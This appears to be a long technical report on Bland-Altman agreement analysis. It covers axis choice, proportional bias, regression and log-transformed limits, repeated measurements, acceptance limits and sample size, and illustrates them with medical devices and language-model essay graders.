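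The best-known case for plotting differences against the reference instead is Krouwer's 2008 letter to *Statistics in Medicine*, *Why Bland-Altman plots should use X, not (Y+X)/2*. Krouwer's X is the reference, which this report calls Y. Companies that make statistics packages have largely accommodated both choices. Analyse-it's documentation recommends the reference if there is one and the average otherwise. MedCalc's manual page, *Bland-Altman plot*, lists the average as the original choice and the reference as an alternative.

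When the reference has very little error, Krouwer's advice is right and Bland and Altman overstated their objection. They wrote in their 1995 abstract that a plot against the standard will "always" appear to show a relation, and repeated in 2012 that the difference between any two variables must be related to each of them. But V(f) is zero when the reference is exact, so if the candidate's errors are also unrelated to the true value, the difference is unrelated to the reference. Their expected correlation of −0.29 assumed that the two sets of readings had equal variances. An undistorted candidate with its own noise always varies more than an exact reference, so this assumption excludes the case the critics had in mind.

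Few references are nearly error-free, though, and a single person's mark for an essay is not, even if a study calls it the gold standard. If the human scores also had an error SD of 6, the slope against them would be −36/136, or −0.26, and the slope against the mean would be zero. Bland's guidance, *When one method of measurement is a "gold standard"*, does not discuss which axis to use. It recommends subtracting the gold standard from the new method and reading the limits as how far the new method may fall below or rise above the gold standard. That advice applies with either axis.

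### Predictions that shrink towards the average

When the candidate is a calibrated prediction of the reference, the plot slopes whether the horizontal axis is the mean or the reference. A prediction is calibrated if items with a predicted score of 70 have reference scores that average 70, and likewise for every other score. Manufacturers often build instruments this way, by measuring something convenient, such as how much light a blood sample absorbs, and fitting a regression that converts it into the quantity doctors want.

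Hopkins (2004), in *Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses*, simulated such an instrument and checked it on 400 new subjects. Regressing the reference on the instrument's readings gave a slope of 1.03, close to the expected value of 1. But when the difference (reference minus instrument) was plotted against the mean of the two, the slope was 0.19, so the instrument seemed to read too low at the top of the range and too high at the bottom.

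The noisy grader from the table shows why. Suppose the average answer is worth 50 and the true SD is 10. If the grader gives an answer 70, that score is probably too high, and the expected reference score is 50 + (100/136) × 20, or 64.7. A regression fitted to predict the reference scores therefore replaces the 70 with 64.7 and pulls every other score towards 50 in the same proportion. This makes the scores more accurate, since s falls from 6.1 to 5.2, but less spread out than the reference, with a variance of 73.5 against 101. The slope against the mean changes from 0.16 to −0.17, and the slope against the reference from −0.01 to −0.27. Only a plot against the prediction is flat, because Cov(X, Y) now equals Var X.

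Hopkins called the slope an artefact, which is only partly fair. Answers with a prediction of 70 do have reference scores that average 70, which is what matters to someone who has only the predicted score of one answer. But answers with a reference score of 70 receive predictions that average about 64.6, so the best answers are scored more than five points too low. This matters when comparing the average scores of a strong and a weak system, because shrinking the individual scores also shrinks the gap between the systems.

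Hopkins concluded that researchers should abandon the plot and use regression. Alan Batterham, who reviewed the article, thought the plot might still be useful in some comparisons. Regressing the reference on the candidate is the right check for a calibrated prediction, but it would wrongly reject the unadjusted grader, because the expected slope is 0.74 even when the grader has noise but no distortion of scale. Hopkins also objected that two unbiased methods will produce a sloping plot if their errors are unequal, and gave an example with error SDs of 1 and 2 and a true SD of 5. This is correct, but the slope in the example is only about 0.06, and detecting it with a probability of one half would take more than 200 subjects.

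### Limits that change along the scale

The limits of agreement need to be adjusted when the band of points really does slope or fan out. Bland and Altman found that the points fanned out when they compared two ultrasound measurements of how fast the heart's muscle fibres shorten, one taken along the heart's long axis and one along its short axis. The two measurements differed far more when the fibres shortened quickly than when they shortened slowly.

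They took the logarithm of every reading and repeated the ordinary calculation. This works because the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. If the methods typically differ by 10% at every size, the raw differences grow with the reading, while the differences between logarithms stay the same. The mean log difference was 0.003 and the limits were −0.098 and 0.106. Raising 10 to those powers turns them into ratios of 0.80 and 1.27. Bland and Altman interpreted this as the short-axis reading being between 0.80 and 1.27 times the long-axis one for about 95% of cases. At a long-axis reading of 1 the range is thus 0.80 to 1.27, and at a reading of 2 it is 1.60 to 2.54. (Their graph subtracts short from long, in which case the ratios are long to short, and the range for short to long would be about 0.78 to 1.25.)

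Bland and Altman recommended only the logarithmic transformation, because no other gives limits that are easy to interpret once converted back. It requires readings above zero and works best when the scatter, and any bias, are proportional to the reading. The heart-fibre data still showed some fanning after the transformation. Where a pattern is too complex for logarithms to correct, they expected the ordinary limits to be too wide rather than too narrow, so that the limits would not lead anyone to accept a poor method. Percentage scores behave differently, since their spread narrows towards both 0 and 100.

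In 1999, Bland and Altman published a more flexible method for handling differences that change with the size of the measurement, along with several new examples. *Accuracy, precision, and agreement statistical tests* (Silveira, Vieira and Siqueira, 2023) describes two of them. In 99 estimates of blood plasma volume, one technique exceeded the other by more at higher volumes. Bland and Altman could correct for this by taking logarithms or by multiplying the lower technique's values by 1.11. In 45 samples of human milk, an enzyme test overestimated the fat content of low-fat samples and underestimated that of high-fat samples. No single multiplier can correct a bias that changes sign, so they let the limits of agreement slope with the size of the measurement.

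MedCalc sets out the calculation, which uses two regressions:

1. Fit a line to the differences, so that the predicted difference is b₀ + b₁M.
2. Find how far each point lies from that line and ignore the sign.
3. Fit a second line to those distances, so that the predicted distance is c₀ + c₁M.
4. Draw the limits at b₀ + b₁M ± 2.46(c₀ + c₁M).

The factor of 2.46 converts an average distance into a 95% range. If the deviations from the line are normal, their absolute values follow a half-normal distribution, which is the right-hand half of the bell curve at double height. Its average is √(2/π), or 0.798, standard deviations. Dividing the predicted distance by 0.798 gives the SD at that point on the scale, and multiplying the SD by 1.96 gives the limit. Together, these steps multiply the distance by 1.96/0.798, which is 2.46.

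In MedCalc's example, with 61 pairs, the lower limit is −2.16 + 0.062M and the upper limit is 2.63 − 0.089M, where M is the mean of the pair. The limits are −1.5 and 1.7 at M = 10, and −1.3 and 1.4 at M = 14. The method can also use curves instead of straight lines, as *The Half-Normal distribution method for measurement error* does to predict how the scatter changes in repeated measurements of coronary artery calcium.

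If the differences are not normal, for example because a grader is usually close but occasionally badly wrong, the investigator can instead use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences as the limits. Then 95% of the observed differences lie between the limits, whatever the shape of the distribution. This method needs much more data, because even with 100 items each limit depends on the two or three most extreme differences at that end. If the differences are normal, percentile limits need about 2.4 times as many items to be as precise as the usual ones. For the 17 people with peak flow meters, the percentile limits would be close to the smallest and largest differences, −81 and 73.

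The MedCalc manual also describes percentile limits as not assuming constant variance. That is true of their coverage over the whole sample. But when the spread of the differences changes with the size of the score, a single pair of percentile limits is too wide where the spread is small and too narrow where it is large, just like the ordinary limits.

### Telling proportional bias from unequal noise

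The regression repair begins by fitting a line to the differences, and that line inherits the problem from the axis dispute. Taffé (2018), in *Effective plots to assess bias and precision in method comparison studies*, worked out what it estimates when the candidate may distort the scale. Let X = α + βT + e and Y = T + f, so that β = 1 means no proportional bias. The slope of difference against mean is then

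2[(β² − 1)V(T) + V(e) − V(f)] / [(β + 1)²V(T) + V(e) + V(f)].

A positive slope can come from a stretched scale (β above 1) or from a noisier candidate. If the candidate compresses the scale and is also noisier than the reference, the compression lowers the slope and the extra noise raises it, so the plot can look flat.

Taffé, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *biasplot*, simulated a case like this. The true values ran from 10 to 40, and the candidate had β = 0.9 and more noise than the reference. The candidate read 2 points too high at the bottom of the range and 1 point too low at the top, but the difference plot showed no sign of bias. In another simulation, the candidate's readings rose faster than the true values, and the reference was twice as noisy. The line on the difference plot sloped gently downwards, although the true bias rose from −2 to 4.

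Real data are just as ambiguous. Bland and Altman interpreted the upward slope in the finger pressures as a bias that grows with blood pressure. The variance was 658 for the finger readings and 542 for the arm readings, with a correlation of 0.83. Those figures fit a finger device that stretches the scale by 12%, if both methods have an error SD of about 10 mm Hg. They fit equally well with no proportional bias and error SDs of 12.7 for the finger and 6.8 for the arm. One reading per method gives two variances and a covariance, which aren't enough to determine four unknowns: β, the spread of the true values, and the noise of each method. Rescaling the finger readings would remove a bias in the first case but introduce one in the second.

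Silveira and colleagues treat the second interpretation as a general rule. Following Shukla and Oldham, they use the slope of the difference against the sum of the readings to test whether two methods are equally precise, and they say it can compare nothing else. The test is valid only if there is no proportional bias, which the investigator has usually not established. It also shares the weakness of the older significance tests. Silveira and colleagues applied it to the 17 peak flow readings, found no significant result on this or their two companion tests, and declared the meters "strictly equivalent", although the limits of agreement are about −80 and 76 litres a minute.

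The two groups of critics also disagree about one of the 1999 data sets, in which an observer and an automatic machine each measured the blood pressure of 85 people three times. The plot of difference against mean is roughly flat. Silveira and colleagues found no significant difference in precision and suggested that the two methods might be interchangeable once the machine's average bias was removed. Taffé used the repeated readings and found that the machine was much noisier than the observer and compressed the scale, with β = 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.94). By that estimate, the machine reads about 20 mm Hg too high at a true pressure of 100 and about 5 too high at 200. Taffé's account is more convincing because repeated readings show directly how noisy each method is, which a flat plot does not.

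In a smaller study of ten patients, Taffé, Halfon and Halfon compared a home blood pressure monitor with a catheter inside the artery (*A new statistical methodology overcame the defects of the Bland & Altman method*). For diastolic pressure, the estimate of β was 1.26 with the 1999 regression but 0.88 with Taffé's method. With so few patients and overlapping confidence intervals, the study cannot show which estimate is closer to the truth.

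Whatever caused the slope, the regression limits still contain about 95% of the differences at a given value of M if the relations are linear and the errors normal. However, someone who has only the candidate reading knows X but not M. Taffé tested how well the fitted line predicts the reference from the candidate. The 50,000 simulated pairs had no proportional bias, but the candidate's error variance was four times the reference's. The 95% prediction ranges from the difference-on-mean line covered 95% of the reference readings overall, but only 82% when the candidate read below zero, near the bottom of its range. Ordinary regression of the reference on the candidate covered 95% in both cases, so it is better for predicting one reading from another.

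To estimate the distortion, Taffé predicts each item's true value by averaging several reference readings and shrinking that average towards the overall average, then regresses the candidate on the prediction. The shrinking matters here for the same reason that it misled people on the difference plot, which is that a calibrated prediction belongs on the horizontal axis. In Taffé's simulations with 5 to 8 reference readings per person, the 95% confidence intervals for β contained the true β 93% of the time, but only 41% of the time when Taffé put the plain average of the readings on the axis instead.

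## Repeated measurements and noise in the reference

Taffé could separate noise from distortion only because the reference method had several readings for each person. Repeated readings also show how much disagreement to expect from noise alone. If the candidate always gives the true value, the difference X − Y is the reference's random error with its sign reversed, and the limits of agreement are ±1.96 times the SD of that error. An investigator with only one reading from each method may blame the candidate for this disagreement.

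### How well each peak flow meter agrees with itself

Repeatability is how closely a method agrees with itself when it measures the same item again. Bland and Altman calculated it for each meter from their 17 subjects' two readings on that meter. The calculation is the same as for comparing two meters, but it uses the difference between each person's two readings on one meter. The average difference should be close to zero. If it clearly isn't, either the first reading affected the second or measuring changed the quantity, for example by tiring the person out.

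In these data the first reading was on average 4.9 litres a minute higher than the second on the large meter and 2.9 lower on the mini meter, and chance easily explains both. Bland and Altman therefore treated the true average as zero. They squared the 17 differences, added them up, divided by 17 and took the square root. For the mini meter the squares add up to 13,479, which gives an SD of 28.2. The repeatability coefficient is twice this, or 56.4 litres a minute, and about 95% of repeat readings should differ by less than that. For the large meter the SD is 21.6 and the coefficient is 43.2. (Analyse-it's *Bland–Altman Plot & Limits of Agreement in Excel* uses 1.96 instead of 2 and gets 55.2 and 42.4.)

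The mini meter's result depends heavily on person 7, who blew 364 and then 460. The square of that difference is 9,216, out of a total of 13,479 for everyone. Bland and Altman suspected a faulty measurement but kept the pair. Without it, the mini meter's coefficient would fall to about 33, making it the more repeatable of the two meters, so these data can't show which meter is more repeatable.

The large meter's coefficient also casts doubt on the 10 litres a minute that Bland and Altman suggested as a harmless difference. The difference between two readings contains the noise twice, so the SD of a single large-meter reading is 21.6/√2, or 15.3. Even a perfect meter would therefore have limits of agreement of about ±30 litres a minute when compared with single readings from it. A doctor who needed agreement to within 10 would have to average several blows on the standard meter when testing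 a replacement. Some of this noise comes from differences between the person's blows, not the meter, which is why the correlation rose when investigators connected two meters in series.

### Disagreement that repeats

Noise accounts for less than half of the disagreement between the two meters. Person 15 blew 178 and 165 on the large meter but 259 and 268 on the mini meter. Each meter's two readings were close, and the gap between the meters was 81 the first time and 103 the second. But for person 7, the large meter read 49 higher than the mini meter on the first pair of readings and 45 lower on the second. With only the first readings, both people would look like ordinary cases of disagreement. Brousseau et al. (2026), who reviewed 29 publications on comparisons with repeated measurements, point out that without repeats nobody can tell disagreement between two methods from poor repeatability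 in one of them.

The simple model of two imperfect readings needs another term to describe person 15. Besides the bias and the noise, the two methods can differ by an amount that is particular to the person and stays the same on repetition. Statisticians call this an interaction between subject and method. For graders, it is item-specific disagreement: a language model might undervalue one unusual but correct proof every time it scores it. The variance of a single difference is then

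s² = candidate's noise variance + reference's noise variance + item-specific variance.

For the peak flow meters, the noise variances are 396 for the mini meter and 234 for the large one. The item-specific variance, estimated from both pairs of readings, is about 787, and person 15 alone accounts for more than half of it. Noise alone would give limits of about ±49 around the bias, and the item-specific variance alone would give about ±55.

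### Averaging the repeats

If an investigator averages each person's two readings on each meter and compares the averages, the limits of agreement will be too narrow for a doctor who will take only one reading. Averaging two readings halves the noise variance, which reduces the SD of the differences from 38.8 to 33.2 litres a minute, so the limits apply only to averages of two blows on each meter. Averaging does give a more precise estimate of the bias, which changes from 2.1 to 6.0 litres a minute, with the mini meter reading higher.

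Bland and Altman's 1986 paper gave a correction. With s₁ and s₂ for the SDs of the differences between repeats on each meter, and s_D for the SD of the differences between the averages, the SD for single readings is

√(s_D² + ¼s₁² + ¼s₂²) = √(33.2² + ¼ × 21.6² + ¼ × 28.2²) = 37.7.

The quarters restore the half of each meter's noise variance that averaging removed. Because s₁² is the variance of a difference between two noisy readings, it is twice the noise variance, so a quarter of it is the missing half. Simply doubling s_D² gives 47.0, which is too large because it treats all the disagreement as noise, including the gap for person 15, which averaging does not reduce.

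Bland later withdrew this formula, apparently by mistake. In a *Correction to section "Measuring agreement using repeated measurements" in Bland and Altman*, he thanked Jan Vandenbroucke for spotting an error and replaced each quarter with a half, which raises the result to 41.6. He justified the change with the general formula that he and Altman had published in 1999:

variance for single readings = s_D² + (1 − 1/m_X)w_X² + (1 − 1/m_Y)w_Y².

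Here m_X and m_Y are the numbers of readings per person by each method, and w_X and w_Y are the SDs of each method's noise in a single reading. With two readings each, the formula adds half of w², which is a quarter of s₁² because w² is half of s₁². The SD of 37.7 was therefore right. Analyse-it's limits for the same data, −67.8 to 79.8 (mini minus large), also imply an SD of 37.7.

The 1999 formula works for any number of repeats. It adds no correction for a method read only once, because 1 − 1/m is then zero, and adds back nearly all of the noise variance for a method read many times. If the number of readings varies from person to person, the formula uses the average of 1/m over all the people.

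### Several pairs from each person

Many studies take several pairs of readings from each subject, and the right analysis depends on whether the true value changes between pairs. An essay's quality stays constant during grading, so it doesn't matter which candidate reading goes with which reference reading. But blood pressure can change from minute to minute, and a language model's ability changes between training checkpoints. When the true value changes, the investigator has to keep each simultaneous pair together, because only the readings in a pair measure the same thing.

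Bland and Altman worked through both cases in 2007, using 60 pairs of heart measurements from 12 patients in surgery, with three to six pairs per patient. The two methods were radionuclide ventriculography (RV), which tracks a radioactive tracer through the heart, and impedance cardiography (IC). (The paper calls the readings ejection fractions in per cent, but values between 2 and 8 look more like cardiac output in litres a minute, the name used in one of its captions.)

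For a changing true value, the calculation uses the 60 differences, RV minus IC, and splits their variance into two parts:

1. Measure how much each patient's differences vary around that patient's own average, and pool the results. This within-person variance is 0.171.
2. Calculate the between-person mean square, which measures how much the patients' average differences vary. It is 4.209. It contains the within-person variance once and the between-person variance about five times, since there are about five pairs per patient.
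3. Subtract 0.171 from 4.209 and divide by 4.98, the exact figure for these unequal numbers of pairs. The between-person variance is 0.811.
4. Add the two parts. The total is 0.981, and its square root, 0.99, is the SD for a single pair from a new patient.

The average of the 60 differences is 0.60, so the limits are −1.3 and 2.5. The between-person part is nearly five times the within-person part, which means most of the disagreement is specific to the patient and repeating the readings would not remove it.

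Bland and Altman used the 1999 formula for the case where each patient's true value is constant. The variance of the 12 patients' differences between average RV and average IC is 0.913, the noise variances are 0.107 for RV and 0.138 for IC, and the average of 1 − 1/m is 0.790. The total variance is 0.913 + 0.790 × (0.107 + 0.138), or 1.106, which gives an SD of 1.05. The SD is slightly larger than before because any real change in a patient's heart now counts as noise.

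| Treatment of the 60 pairs | SD | Limits (RV minus IC) |
|---|---|---|
| As if from 60 different patients | 0.96 | −1.28 to 2.49 |
| As 12 pairs of averages | 0.96 | −1.16 to 2.58 |
| Changing true value | 0.99 | −1.34 to 2.54 |
| Constant true value | 1.05 | −1.46 to 2.66 |

MedCalc's *Bland-Altman plot with multiple measurements per subject* gives limits of agreement of −1.35 and 2.77 for the constant case. These are as far apart as Bland and Altman's limits, but MedCalc centres them on 0.71, the average over the 12 patients, while Bland and Altman used 0.60, the average over the 60 pairs. MedCalc's choice is better here. When patients differ far more than repeats do, a sixth pair from one patient adds very little information, so a patient with six pairs shouldn't get twice the weight of a patient with three.

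In 2019 W. S. Jones published a letter reporting an arithmetic error in the 2007 paper, and Bland wrote a rejoinder. Three rows of the paper's printed data table also have the wrong patient number. For example, the table assigns a reading of 3.12 to patient 6, whose other RV readings are all about 6. These mistakes affect anyone who redoes the calculation, because the formula for the 4.98 uses the sum of the squares of each patient's number of pairs. That sum is 314 from the printed table but 312 in the paper's calculation.

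Treating the 60 pairs as independent barely changes the limits in the table, and clustering usually has little effect on their width. Bland and Altman cite a study with 2,390 observations from only seven patients. Even there, if each patient had supplied an equal share, the ordinary formula would understate s by only about 7% on average. Clustering has a much larger effect on the precision of the estimates. In the heart data, the standard error of the bias is 0.12 if the 60 pairs count as independent, but 0.28 if it is calculated from the 12 patients' averages. In the seven-patient study, treating all 2,390 observations as independent would make the bias seem to be known almost exactly, although seven patients provide very little information about the next one.

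Another case of double counting comes from a comparison of two kidney scans. The investigators expressed each kidney's filtration as a percentage of the patient's total and entered both kidneys in the analysis. If the left kidney's share was 5 points higher on one scan than on the other, the right kidney's share had to be 5 points lower, so the average difference had to be zero.

Bland and Altman's calculations also assume that one person's repeated differences are independent of each other, which is doubtful during an operation. When they plotted the differences in order, some patients showed clear trends, and they left the consequences to further research. *A multivariate hierarchical Bayesian approach to measuring agreement* (Schluter, 2009) offers more flexible versions of both models that can handle missing readings and more than two methods at once. One example compares an observer's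 step counts with those of three pedometers as nine preschoolers walked slowly, walked normally and ran. The true number of steps changed with the pace, so Schluter modelled the differences between simultaneous counts. Taking differences removes the effect of pace but makes it impossible to recover each device's own repeatability.

### One human grader or the average of several

The choice of reference matters a lot when human graders disagree. Suppose a language-model grader has a noise SD of 4 points and a single human has a noise SD of 8. The model's item-specific disagreement with the humans has an SD of 3. The human graders' errors are independent of each other, and the table leaves out any bias.

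| Comparison | Variance of the differences | 95% of differences lie within |
|---|---|---|
| Model and one human | 16 + 64 + 9 = 89 | 18.5 |
| Model and the mean of four humans | 16 + 16 + 9 = 41 | 12.6 |
| One human and another | 64 + 64 = 128 | 22.2 |
| One human and the mean of four others | 64 + 16 = 80 | 17.5 |
| Perfect grader and one human | 64 | 15.7 |

The first two rows use the same model, and its limits shrink from 18.5 to 12.6 only because averaging four humans cuts their noise variance from 64 to 16. The 1999 formula converts the variance of the differences with four humans, 41, into the variance with one human: 41 + ¾ × 64 = 89. With an unlimited number of humans, the limits would be 9.8, reflecting only the model's own noise and item-specific disagreement. To estimate that figure, a developer can use two human scores per answer to estimate the human noise variance, then subtract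 it from 89.

If the model is going to replace one human marker, the fair comparison is between the 18.5 for the model and one human and the 22.2 for two humans. Moving an essay from one human marker to the model would then change its score slightly less, on average, than moving it to another human. If the scores are meant to reflect the judgment of a panel, the mean of several humans is the better reference, and the model should be compared with a human who is not on the panel. The figures are then 12.6 for the model and 17.5 for the human.

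Comparing the model's 12.6 with the 22.2 for two humans would make the model look too good, because only the model would benefit from the averaging. Comparing a human with a panel that includes them makes the human look too good, because their own errors are then part of the reference. In this example, the human's limits would fall from 17.5 to 13.6. *On Jones et al.'s method for extending Bland-Altman plots* (Christensen, Borgbjerg and colleagues, 2020) discusses limits of this kind, which show how far one observer may be from the mean of all observers. They are useful for checking how consistent a panel is, but they are not a fair standard for a model from outside the panel.

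Averaging the candidate's scores is also fair if the developer will do the same when using the grader. Running the model five times and averaging its scores would reduce its noise variance from 16 to 3.2, and the limits against four humans from 12.6 to 10.4. If the developer will run it only once per answer, 12.6 is the correct figure. The estimate of human noise must come from different people scoring the same answers, because one person scoring twice may repeat an idiosyncratic judgment and appear more reliable than they are.

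## Deciding whether the limits are narrow enough

Altman and Bland wrote that the question was always how closely two methods agreed, not whether they did. The same limits of agreement can be narrow enough for one school and too wide for another, because each sets its own acceptance limit. A school whose human markers already differ by up to 22.2 points on the same essay might accept a language-model grader with limits of ±18.5 points. A school that needs marks to be right to within 5 points would have to reject both the model and its human markers.

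### Where an acceptance limit comes from

The best basis for the acceptance limit is the decision that the scores will be used to make. Suppose a course has a single pass mark of 50, a language model marks the essays, and a teacher re-marks every essay that the model scores between 45 and 55. If the model is never more than 5 points from the teacher, every essay the teacher doesn't re-mark will pass or fail just as it would have with the teacher's mark. The acceptance limit is therefore 5 points. A wider band for re-marking would allow a larger limit, but the teacher would have to re-mark more essays.

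Few published limits are derived so clearly. In *Reliability of blood tests taken from the peripheral intravenous catheter*, the investigators set a limit for each laboratory value with their clinical staff, and also drew on earlier studies and US federal laboratory standards. In *Contactless and continuous monitoring of respiratory rate in a hospital ward*, the investigators chose a limit of 1.2 breaths a minute, stricter than the 3 that clinicians typically accept, because a more accurate monitor should better detect changes in a patient's condition. They sent their analysis plan to the Norwegian medicines regulator before the study began, so they could not relax the limit after seeing the results.

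Investigators sometimes derive the acceptable limit from the same data they will judge against it. *Acceptability Limits for Inter-instrument Variability in Viral Serological Tests* found no industry standard for its two instruments and estimated a threshold of 5% by resampling its own measurements. Such a threshold describes how much the instruments differ, so it would have been larger if they had differed more. The paper acknowledges that acceptable limits should be set in advance and that its 5% threshold needs outside validation.

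### A cheap ultrasound probe

Another option is to compare the limits with how much trained people disagree. Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026) did this in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*. They tested whether a neural network trained on hospital ultrasound images could measure fetal heads on images from a $1,350 handheld probe. The same sonographer scanned each patient with the probe and a hospital machine on the same day. The network's average error was 2.3 mm on hospital images like those it was trained on, but 16.1 mm when its handheld measurements were compared with the hospital record.

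The international guideline on fetal measurement recommends checking operators against 95% limits of agreement but doesn't specify values for those limits. Gao and colleagues took their values from a 2012 study by Sarris and colleagues, in which three experienced sonographers measured 175 scans. The limits were ±4.9% between different observers and ±3.0% for one observer measuring twice. Gao and colleagues used ±4.9% as their main criterion because all their comparisons involved different observers. This is about ±15 mm for the average head circumference in their study, 312 mm.

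This criterion can show that replacing a sonographer with the network adds no more disagreement than replacing one sonographer with another, but not that a 15 mm error is harmless. If doctors are already making bad decisions because sonographers disagree, a network that meets the criterion will preserve the problem.

| Comparison (first minus second) | Patients | Bias, % | Limits of agreement, % | Patients within ±4.9% |
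|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and hospital record | 18 | −1.1 | −14.4 to 12.2 | 10 |
| Manual tracing and hospital record | 18 | 0.7 | −6.6 to 8.0 | 16 |
| Network and manual tracing | 18 | −1.8 | −8.8 to 5.2 | 13 |
| Network and sonographer's calipers | 10 | −2.7 | −5.4 to 0.1 | 9 |
| Network plus a constant, and calipers | 10 | 0.0 | −2.8 to 2.8 | 10 |

(The manual tracings and the caliper measurements use the handheld image itself, so only the hospital record involves a different machine.)

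Only the comparison in the last row meets the ±4.9% criterion. Even a person tracing the skull on the handheld image fails it against the hospital record, so some of the network's disagreement with that record comes from the change of machine rather than the network. The tracings' true agreement with the record is probably worse, because the person tracing could see the hospital measurement.

The two patients outside the ±4.9% band probably account for less of the width of the tracing limits than Gao and colleagues claim. One tracing differed from the record by 8.0%, but the other differed by only about 5%. A rough calculation from the published bias and limits shows that without both patients the SD would still be about 3%, and at least one limit would be near 6% or beyond. Gao and colleagues prefer to cite the 16 patients within the band because the differences are not normally distributed,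 but 16 out of 18 is weak evidence, since the 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from 65% to 99%.

Excluding patients before the analysis had more influence. The investigators left out ten of 28 because the tracing and the hospital record differed by more than 10%, which they took to mean that the record belonged to a different image. This is plausible, since all ten differed by at least 17% and nobody else by more than 8%. But the rule also guarantees that every tracing in the table is within 10% of its record, and a clinic that relied on such records would still have to deal with the mismatches.

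The last row passes because the network read lower than the sonographer's calipers in all ten patients, by 8.1 mm on average. For each patient, Gao and colleagues estimated a correction from the other nine and added it to the network's reading. This moved the limits without narrowing them. The researchers thought of the correction after seeing the results, and it worsened agreement with the hospital record.

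### Allowing for a small sample

The outer ends of the confidence intervals for the limits of agreement should also fall inside the acceptance limit. With a multiplier of 1.96, the standard error of each limit of agreement is about 1.71 s/√n.

Suppose the essay grader from the pass-mark example has a bias of 0.5 points and an s of 2. The limits are −3.4 and 4.4, both within the acceptance limit of 5. With 20 essays, the standard error of the upper limit is 1.71 × 2/√20, or 0.76. Multiplying this by 2.09, from the t distribution, gives a margin of error of 1.6. The upper limit could therefore be as high as 6.0, which is above 5, so the grader fails. With 200 essays, the same calculation gives 4.9, so the grader passes.

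| Essays | Upper limit | Upper confidence bound, approximate | Upper confidence bound, exact | Within 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 6.5 | No |
| 100 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 5.2 | No |
| 200 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.9 | Yes |

Bland's usual recommendation of 100 subjects would not be enough here, because the upper limit is so close to the acceptance limit.

The exact column corrects a flaw in the approximate formula, which places the confidence interval symmetrically around the limit. A small sample can easily give an s that is much too low, so the true limit is more likely to be far outside the estimate than far inside it. The exact upper bound is

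bias + s × t*/√n,

where t* is the 97.5th percentile of a noncentral t distribution, a skewed relative of the ordinary t distribution, with n − 1 degrees of freedom and a noncentrality parameter of 1.96√n. Statistical software can calculate it. For the outer bound of the lower limit, the plus becomes a minus.

*The appropriateness of Bland-Altman's approximate confidence intervals for limits of agreement* (Shieh, 2018) compares the approximate and exact formulas on the 85 blood pressures from Bland and Altman's 1999 paper. The approximate interval for the upper limit was 14.9 to 29.4 mm Hg, and the exact interval was 15.8 to 30.4 mm Hg. A difference of about 1 mm Hg would rarely matter, but the gap grows as the sample shrinks, which is why Carkeet argued for exact intervals in 2015.

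Whether the corrected ultrasound network meets Gao and colleagues' main criterion of ±4.9% depends on the formula used for the confidence intervals of its limits. They don't report these intervals, but the table implies an s of about 1.43% for the ten patients. The approximate formula gives outer bounds of −4.6% and 4.5%, which meet the criterion, but the exact formula gives about −5.5% and 5.4%, which don't. Ten patients are too few to settle the question. With either formula, the bounds are too wide to support the claim that the network agrees with a sonographer as closely as one observer agrees with themselves, which would require bounds within ±3.0%.

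Investigators can choose the sample size in advance in two ways. The older way is to decide how precisely they want to estimate each limit. *Validation of the Posture Analyzing and Virtual Reconstruction (PAViR) System* did this for a camera that measures the angle of the leg. The investigators expected an s of 0.40 degrees and wanted to estimate each limit to within 0.20 degrees, so they calculated that they needed 54 people. This approach works for any acceptance limit, but it doesn't ensure that a good method will pass.

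The other way is to fix the probability of passing. Gerke (2020), in *Reporting Standards for a Bland–Altman Agreement Analysis*, describes a method that Lu and colleagues published in 2016. It uses the expected bias, the expected s and the acceptance limit to find how many pairs will give, say, an 80% chance that both confidence bounds fall within that limit. The essay grader would need about 290 essays. If its true bias and s are 0.5 and 2, a study of 200 essays would pass it only about two times in three, because the estimates vary from sample to sample. The respiratory study did a similar calculation by simulating 10,000 trials of each size from existing data.

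### Counting the points inside the limits

Many papers omit the acceptance limit and instead report how many points lie between the limits of agreement, but about 95% of points fall there however poorly the methods agree.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *An edge detection-based deep learning approach for tear meniscus height measurement*, used a neural network to measure the strip of tears along the lower eyelid, which helps doctors diagnose dry eye. They reported that 244 of 250 points (97.6%) were "within the 95% CI" on the Bland-Altman plot and offered this, with the regression line, as evidence of high consistency with an expert. (They presumably meant the limits of agreement, because a 95% confidence interval for the bias would be far narrower and would contain few of the points.)

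The same paper also reports a more useful count, based on a tolerance that Wang and colleagues set before comparing the methods. They defined a measurement as accurate if it came within 3 pixels, or about 0.035 mm, of the reference value. The network achieved this for 94.8% of images and the expert for 97.0%. The network had a larger share of points between the limits of agreement, 97.6% against 93.9%, but this doesn't show that it is more accurate, because each set of limits is calculated from its own data, while the 3-pixel tolerance is the same for both.

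Two measurements can agree poorly even when nearly all the points fall within the limits of agreement. *Assessing the agreement between the partners at care transitions measure* compared two questionnaires about leaving hospital. The limits were −31.5 and 4.6, so the two questionnaires could differ by more than 30 points for the same patient, although only 7 of 196 points (3.6%) fell outside the limits.

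The proportion of differences inside a fixed acceptance limit is a good statistic because it requires no assumption of normality and shows directly how often the methods will differ too much. If the essay grader's differences are normal, about 98.5% of them will be within 5 points. *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* (Vallejos, 2026) reviews a growing literature on this proportion, which statisticians call the probability of agreement.

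### Coefficients that give a single number

The concordance correlation coefficient, which Lin introduced in 1989, is the best-known attempt to improve on ordinary correlation without abandoning its scale from −1 to 1. Its formula is

concordance = 2S_XY / (S_X² + S_Y² + (X̄ − Ȳ)²),

where S_XY is the covariance of the two methods' readings, S_X² and S_Y² are their variances, and X̄ and Ȳ are their averages. As Vallejos explains, it equals the ordinary correlation r multiplied by a penalty for bias and for unequal spread:

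C_b = 2 / (v + 1/v + u²).

Here v is the ratio of the two standard deviations, and u is the difference between the averages divided by the square root of the product of the standard deviations. The penalty factor C_b is 1 if the methods have the same average and standard deviation, and lower otherwise. It therefore penalizes a method that doubles every reading, which r does not.

However, the coefficient still depends on how much the items vary. In the simple model of two imperfect readings, it equals 2V(T)/(2V(T) + s² + bias²), where V(T) is the variance of the true values. For the essay grader, with its bias of 0.5 and s of 2, the coefficient is 0.98 in a class whose true marks have an SD of 10 and 0.65 in a class where the SD is 2. Both classes have the same limits of agreement, −3.4 and 4.4, and the same risk of a wrong mark.

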